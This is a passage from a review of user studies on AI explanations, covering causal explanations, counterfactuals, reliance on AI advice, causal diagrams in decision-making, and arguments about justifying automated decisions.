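| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| One relevant feature that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. If we give no credit for that answer, people given the ordinary causal chain got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, and people given no explanation got about 4.2.

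The ordinary causal chain did significantly better than either the single feature or no explanation. The detailed version did not differ significantly from any of the others, so the added detail brought no measurable benefit, although groups of 30 are too small to show that it did any harm.

"This action is likely to increase that feature" is already a causal claim. The more successful explanation also linked that effect to the AI's goal, so the experiment supports giving people a connected chain of causes rather than an isolated one. People also rated the causal chain as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the single feature. Their ratings of how well they understood did not differ significantly between the two explanations, although their predictions did. The method requires someone to draw the causal graph in advance, which is much easier for nine features of a game than for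 a language model.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked people to identify an AI's goal. They trained four AIs to play the arcade game Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 people saw moments from these games with an explanation and chose the AI's goal from the four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Everyone saw all four kinds of explanation being compared, none of which the researchers present as causal.

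| Explanation | Correct answers | Average self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of what the AI did at a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the AI's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Statement of the AI's next move | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heatmap of what most influenced the next move | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the statement of the next move almost as well as the video, but their accuracy with the statement was close to chance. Although the statement is short and easy to follow, it doesn't show which of the four goals the AI is pursuing, since a move to the left could serve any of them. When people were "very confident" in an answer based on the statement, they were right only 21% of the time.

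The reward forecast received the lowest ratings but produced the second-best score. Most of its advantage came from one goal. Only the AI whose goal was to lose a life had negative reward forecasts, so people could recognise it by the minus signs. With the heatmaps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen that matter to the AI may differ from those people consider important for the same goal.

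Confidence predicted accuracy better for the video. People were right 31% of the time when they felt unconfident, 56% when confident and 60% when very confident. Across the whole study, though, the researchers found only a weak link between confidence and accuracy. They conclude that developers shouldn't rely on users' ratings to judge whether an explanation works.

### Fewer features, shorter answers

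To test the effect of simplicity, researchers need to vary it while keeping everything else the same. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that did this with 3,800 people. The models estimated the prices of apartments in New York. Some people saw a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Others saw one that used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Within each group, half saw the model's formula and half saw only its predictions. The two models' rounded predictions were identical for the apartments in the experiment, so any difference in people's answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

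In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and then guessed what the model would predict for twelve more. Those who saw the two-feature formula came closest. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind people who saw no formula.

This is good evidence that a short formula helps people predict a model's output and that a long one can be worse than no formula. But the short formula fully described a simple model, so the experiment supports using simple models more than it supports giving simplified explanations of complicated ones.

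Seeing a model's formula also made people less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This effect almost disappeared when the researchers pointed out which apartments were unusual, so the formula had probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

Complexity doesn't always reduce accuracy. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a system's rules became more and more complicated. People took longer and found the task harder, but they made few extra mistakes. This result may differ because people can check a list of conditions one at a time, whereas few can multiply and add eight numbers in their heads.

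An experiment in *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021) varied the length of explanations. An AI agent explained its next action by giving either all the main points of its plan or only the first, such as that it needed a key. Only one of three ratings differed significantly between the two versions. Some people were content to know that the agent needed the key, while others wanted to know what would happen once it had it. A longer explanation can improve understanding when it corrects a likely misreading, as it did when Xuan and colleagues' chatbot told people what a SHAP chart could not show.

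### What people value in a counterfactual

Domnich and colleagues used CounterEval, a set of ratings by 206 people, to find out what people want from counterfactual explanations. Each person rated 30 explanations for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. The researchers excluded ten people, mainly for signs of careless answering, and tried to predict satisfaction from the other ratings.

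The two best predictors of satisfaction were feasibility, meaning whether a person could make the suggested change, and trust, which here meant believing that the change would bring about the desired result. Completeness was the third best. Without feasibility and trust, the other qualities still explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction.

Both of the top qualities concern what would happen if someone acted on the explanation, which fits the argument for counterfactuals that account for real-world causes. But the participants judged only whether a suggestion seemed likely to work, and nobody tested whether it would. They may also have let their overall impression of each explanation influence every rating. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), which presents the same survey, gives this as a likely reason why nearly all the qualities were correlated.

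Complexity ratings were largely independent of ratings of the other qualities. Domnich and colleagues take this to suggest that more detail doesn't necessarily make people less satisfied. But complexity may still affect satisfaction. People rated it from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), and a correlation can miss its effect because the ideal, 0, is in the middle of the scale. Suppose five explanations have complexity ratings of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and satisfaction ratings of 2, 4, 6, 4 and 2. The correlation is zero, even though complexity completely determines satisfaction. The real ratings show a weaker form of this pattern. Satisfied people mostly gave complexity ratings near 0, and dissatisfied people more often chose the extremes.

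The survey measured understanding only in a very limited sense. Its "understandability" question asked whether people understood the phrasing, mainly to identify those with poor English, and participants did not have to predict what an AI would do.

The right amount of detail also seems to depend on the reader. People with medical training or machine learning experience rated the explanations differently from other participants, while age and education made no significant difference. According to ERR Novaator, participants with a medical or technical background often preferred more detailed and complex explanations, while ordinary users often cared more about trust and simplicity.

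## Do these explanations help people make better decisions?

Researchers measure people's decisions, their understanding of an AI system, and their trust in it separately, because people can make good decisions without understanding the system if it is accurate and they always follow it. They can also understand it fairly well and still follow it when they shouldn't.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to give a system the benefit of the doubt, and measures reliance by how often people use the system's predictions. The aim is appropriate reliance, or following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution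 Plans* (2026), people were overreliant if they approved an AI-written draft containing an error, and underreliant if they found fault with an error-free draft.

To measure appropriate reliance, we need to know both how often people follow the AI when it is right and how often they correct it when it is wrong. Counting how often they agree with it isn't enough, because people who agree equally often can differ widely in accuracy. Suppose a lender's AI is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and two loan officers each accept 80 of its recommendations. The first accepts the 80 correct ones and reverses the other 20, so all 100 decisions are right. The second accepts all 20 mistakes and reverses 20 correct recommendations, so only 60 decisions are right.

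### Fluent reasons and stated probabilities

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 100 students visual puzzles in which the student chooses one of eight panels to complete a grid. One group of 20 worked alone. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation from a language model, a heatmap, or the probability the AI gave to each option. The researchers picked the puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten. They then repeated the experiment with 80 students and logic questions from the law school admission test, replacing the heatmap with an explanation written by an expert.

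| Task | What people saw with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
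| Logic | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In the puzzles, people with fluent explanations seem to have missed more of the AI's mistakes than people with probabilities. They corrected 13 out of 80, compared with 30 out of 80 for people with probabilities. These samples are small, and the differences across the four AI groups were not statistically significant (p = .055). Neither were the differences in overall accuracy. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models, so the two groups may have faced different mistakes.

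To correct an AI mistake, people had to notice it and then find the right answer among the other seven. Students working alone solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so some who had AI help may have noticed that the AI was wrong but chosen another wrong answer.

Copying the AI every time would have scored 60%, about the same as the group with probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that this group would have reached 69.5% by accepting the AI's answer when its first choice was well ahead of its second, and otherwise keeping their own. The calculation was done afterwards on the same answers, so the policy still needs to be tested on new people.

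For the logic questions, the language model's explanations were clearly the best support, and the people who saw them were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%. Cohen and colleagues suggest this may be partly because readers can check a written argument directly against a written question, but have to translate a written account of a visual puzzle back into shapes. The researchers can't be sure, because they used a different AI for the logic questions. The probabilities were also less informative on the logic questions, because the AI was often very confident in wrong answers. Even with the best support, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

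In a smaller study, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, but the explanation didn't raise it further (48.8%). Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

### What explanations add on average

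*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles in which people classified cases with or without AI help. People who had an AI's predictions and explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help. Most of that benefit came from the predictions. In comparisons involving 7,706 people, adding explanations to the predictions improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that would be about 1.4 points.

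Even this may overstate the benefit, which was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which was not statistically significant. The effect on performance was 0.11 for feature attributions and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences between types of explanation were not significant either.

Haag's analysis covers people who had to choose the right category for a case, such as a loan officer deciding whether someone will repay. A refused applicant who wants to know what income would be enough is making a different decision, so the result for counterfactuals doesn't mean they are useless to that applicant.

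*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests that the average benefit is so small because an explanation can only improve a decision if it contains information about the right answer that the person doesn't already have. The paper reanalyses two earlier studies. In one, people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation helped. In the other, people judged the sentiment of a text. The explanations added little to what people could see by reading it, and their judgments improved very little.

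A faithful explanation may not help a loan officer make a better decision. "The model doubles income and adds savings" explains the score, but the officer can't tell from it whether this applicant will repay. It becomes useful if the officer also knows that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month, because the officer can then see that the score is based on an income that is about to change.

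An explanation can also help by making a mistake obvious. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports an exploratory study of 286 people, who relied less on the AI's wrong answers when the explanation made the errors easier to spot. This works only if the explanation shows something that people can check.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept the AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with a task about reducing the carbohydrates in meals. When the AI was wrong, people who had to think first followed it less often than people who simply received explanations, but both groups still did worse than people with no AI. Across all cases, both groups did better than people with no AI.

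Making a language model's explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to help people make better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations. It was lower with both extremely persuasive explanations and those of low persuasiveness, so persuasiveness may not have caused the drop.

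### Asking questions and correcting the model

If a fixed explanation leaves out what a particular person needs, letting them ask for it might help. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking 42 people to predict hourly bike rentals with help from an explainable boosting machine, a readable model that adds up a curve for each feature. The researchers had deliberately trained it on too little data, so it made mistakes such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Everyone saw the model's predictions and curves. Half could also question a chatbot about them, and the other half had a fixed list of questions and answers.

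After 16 practice cases with feedback, people made new predictions without the chatbot or the list.

| Measure | Chatbot | Fixed list | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 (the model alone) |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
| Weak spots in the model identified | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

None of the differences between the chatbot and the list was significant. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, and participants made little use of the help they had. Both groups beat the model, but we can't credit the explanations, because no group worked without them. People may have learned from the feedback, or already known that fewer people cycle in a strong wind. Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger study to separate these possibilities.

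In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people correct the AI's reasoning. Their skin disease model first predicts whether a photo shows features such as "plaque" or "scale", then calculates a diagnosis from those predictions alone. A doctor who disagrees with a prediction can adjust it with a slider and see whether the diagnosis changes. This is a causal intervention on variables with names a doctor recognises.

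Twelve people with expertise in skin disease each diagnosed ten images with help from a model that got seven of the ten right. The seven people who corrected the model's list of features were right 78.6% of the time, and the five who made no corrections were right 78.0% of the time. Only 14 of the 93 corrections changed the model's diagnosis. Users often made the list more accurate without improving the diagnosis, probably because the model weighted the features differently than a person would.

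Doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 66% of the images where they made corrections and 82% of the images where they didn't. Furby and colleagues think making corrections helped doctors match their trust to the model's 70% accuracy. But the doctors chose when to make corrections, and may have done so mostly when they already disagreed with the model. Agreeing close to 70% of the time also doesn't show that they agreed when the model was right.

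In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from an AI. Those who saw the features behind the advice, such as the total value of their cards, made better moves than those who saw only the advice (p = 0.042). This is weak evidence because the researchers tested only for an improvement, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. Players who made corrections agreed with the AI more often, but their moves were not significantly better.

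### When causal information makes decisions worse

Researchers have also tested whether knowing what causes something in the world, rather than what causes an AI's output, helps people decide what to do. This matters for recourse, because an applicant needs to know how a pay rise or a gift would affect their finances.

In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked people to advise Jane, a new student who wants to avoid gaining weight. The options were a 30-minute walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends and watching less television. The researchers counted the diet as correct because it was the most direct cause of weight change. Some participants also saw a diagram of the causes of weight gain. Other experiments asked about managing type 2 diabetes, a condition most participants had no personal experience with.

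| Topic and participants | Correct without causal information | Correct with a diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Weight, repeated with new people | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Diabetes, people without the disease | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Diabetes, people without the disease, repeated | 66.9% | 86.6% |
| Diabetes, people with type 2 diabetes | 61.5% | 50.0% |

The diagram helped people with an unfamiliar topic and hurt them with a familiar one, though the last row includes only 23 people and the drop was not significant. It affected confidence in the same way. The share of people who were very confident fell from 83% to 70% for weight and rose from 42% to 69% for diabetes. Explaining the causes of weight gain in words instead of a diagram also lowered accuracy, so trouble reading the arrows can't be the only reason people did worse.

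One possible reason is that the diagram showed several causes of weight gain, which made more of the options look reasonable. With the diagram, the share of people who recommended the weekend walk rose from 9.1% to 14.5%. In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) tested this idea by comparing full diagrams with small ones that showed only the causes relevant to the best answer. Their questions covered familiar topics such as saving money, buying a house and raising money for charity.

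| Experiment | No diagram | Small | Small with two extra causes | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (263 people) | 68% | 84% | Not tested | 68% |
| Twelve topics (300 people) | 59% | 73% | Not tested | 60% |
| Twelve topics (400 people) | 54% | 75% | 63% | 59% |
| Twelve topics, people chose their diagram (800 people) | 65% | 80% | 77% | 70% |

People consistently did better with small diagrams than with no diagram or a full one, and adding just two causes removed much of the benefit. In another experiment, colouring the relevant part of the full diagram orange raised accuracy from 65% to 81%. People's main difficulty therefore seems to be finding the part that matters, rather than the amount of information.

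When people could choose, they generally didn't ask for too much detail. They picked the small diagram 42% of the time and the full one 14%. They chose no diagram 21% of the time, and were right least often when they did. Because people chose for themselves, the last row of the table doesn't prove that the diagrams caused the differences in accuracy.

These experiments support simple causal explanations, but only when whoever draws the diagram already knows the best answer. A small diagram can push people towards a weaker choice. One question was about Daniel, who wants to lose weight and spends his weekends cooking and watching television. Without a diagram, 96% of people told him to add more vegetables to his recipes, and 1% told him to fast-forward through the commercials. With a small diagram showing that food advertising affects diet and diet affects weight, 44% told him to fast-forward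 through the commercials. Kleinberg and Marsh did not count either answer as wrong, but they note that acting on the more direct cause, in this case diet, is more likely to work.

If an AI explains a recommendation by showing only the causes that support it, people might be more likely to follow it when it is wrong. A lender could avoid this by asking applicants what change they are considering, such as a new job, and showing how it would affect their score, whether or not it would be enough for approval.

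Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, found the harmful effect again with 337 people and four questions about health and retirement savings. People were right 61.6% of the time with no causal information, 53.5% when they got it as text and 50.1% when they got it as a diagram. Kleinberg worked on all three papers, so no independent team has confirmed the result yet.

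The researchers also asked people to explain their choices. Many relied on things that weren't in the diagrams, such as whether a diet would be hard to keep up. One thought that people take too much medication and recommended exercise instead. People who saw a diagram did better if they said they had relied only on the information in it. People who read a text did worse if it partly matched what they already believed. Combining new causal information with existing beliefs seems to be harder than using either alone. A loan applicant would have to combine them, because they already know a lot about their own finances.

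### Trust in a decision that may be wrong

Other studies measure whether people like an explanation, or trust a decision more because of it. In *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations of an AI's diagnosis. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, and the stand-ins for patients were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. A hospital could use this to decide how to word an explanation, but satisfaction doesn't show whether a patient or doctor would notice a wrong diagnosis.

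UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes an experiment in which 859 adults in the United Kingdom imagined losing a court case where the judge had used AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute much of the increase in trust to people feeling that the court had treated them with respect.

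Treating people with respect is a benefit even when they lose. Fewer appeals are a benefit only when the rulings are right. Suppose 100 people lose their cases, 20 of them wrongly, and half of each group would normally appeal. If explanations persuade a fifth of the would-be appellants in each group not to, appeals fall from 50 to 40. Eight of those ten people avoid an appeal they should lose, but the other two have to live with a wrong ruling.

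A better explanation would lead to fewer appeals against correct rulings and more against wrong ones, because it would show people what the court had got wrong. The reported results don't separate these two kinds of appeal, so we can't tell from them which of these effects the explanations had. In its ruling on the Austrian credit dispute, the Court of Justice of the European Union valued explanations because they help people contest automated decisions, so by that standard a drop in appeals is not in itself a success.

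### Choosing not to look

Explanations can't improve people's decisions if they don't read them. Infobae describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people acting as loan officers reviewed real applications for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to find out why an AI had rated one applicant as riskier than another, even though the explanation could have revealed that race or gender had played a part. They skipped explanations more often when their bonus depended on the loan being repaid.

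Chan concludes that people avoid explanations that might complicate a profitable decision or make them morally uncomfortable. If so, making explanations shorter or more accurate won't solve the problem, because people aren't avoiding them for being hard to read. Chan recommends that companies change employees' incentives and check that they use the explanations.

People may also skip explanations for more innocent reasons. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician expected to open an explanation only when the AI's estimate of a patient's risk didn't match their own. This saves time and focuses attention on cases where one of the two must be wrong. But if the clinician and the AI both underestimate a patient's risk, the clinician won't see the explanation that might have exposed the mistake. A clinic could reduce this danger by asking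 staff to check the explanations for a random sample of cases where they agree with the AI.

### Justifying a decision without explaining it

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that people affected by an automated decision need a justification more than an explanation. It distinguishes motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. In one example, John donates blood to find out whether he has an infectious disease. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he put other people at risk when he could have asked his doctor for a test.

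They argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide motivating reasons but fail to do so. People can still provide normative reasons for a decision by arguing about whether it is right, even when nobody understands the model. Suppose an AI places a patient low in the queue for a kidney. To justify this, a hospital might compare how urgently each patient needs a transplant and how likely it is to succeed, and insist that race must play no part.

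Babic and colleagues are right that explaining a decision doesn't make it fair. It also doesn't settle every ethical question about using AI. If a model predicts when a patient will die, for example, a doctor can understand the calculation and still not know whether the patient would want to hear the prediction.

They also argue, as London did with the example of aspirin, that people can reasonably trust something they don't understand if there is good evidence that it works. This is a good reason to rely on a thoroughly tested AI in general, but it is less helpful to Tom, who may want to know whether the hospital entered his test results correctly.

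Babic and colleagues argue that understanding isn't enough for trust either. They imagine a system for allocating organs that is simple and otherwise fair, but marks patients down for driving a red sports car. Anyone who understood this system would trust it less, and they would be right to. The example therefore favours explanations if the aim is appropriate reliance rather than maximum trust. Without an explanation, the hospital could have gone on giving good medical reasons for the queue and never noticed the rule about cars.

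Some justifications also depend on what caused the decision. Babic and colleagues describe a queue in which 50 older White patients in poor health are all ahead of 50 younger Black patients in good health, which they find hard to justify. One possible defence is that a random draw set the order, but the hospital can use it only if there really was a random draw. They also compare justification to an appeal, in which judges review the trial judge's stated reasons, not the trial judge's private motives. But evidence of a bribe would matter, as they admit in a footnote, because the bribe may have caused the ruling.

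A hospital therefore has to publish good reasons for the order of its queue and also check whether its software orders the queue by those reasons. For instance, it could change only the car in Tom's record and see whether his place in the queue changes.
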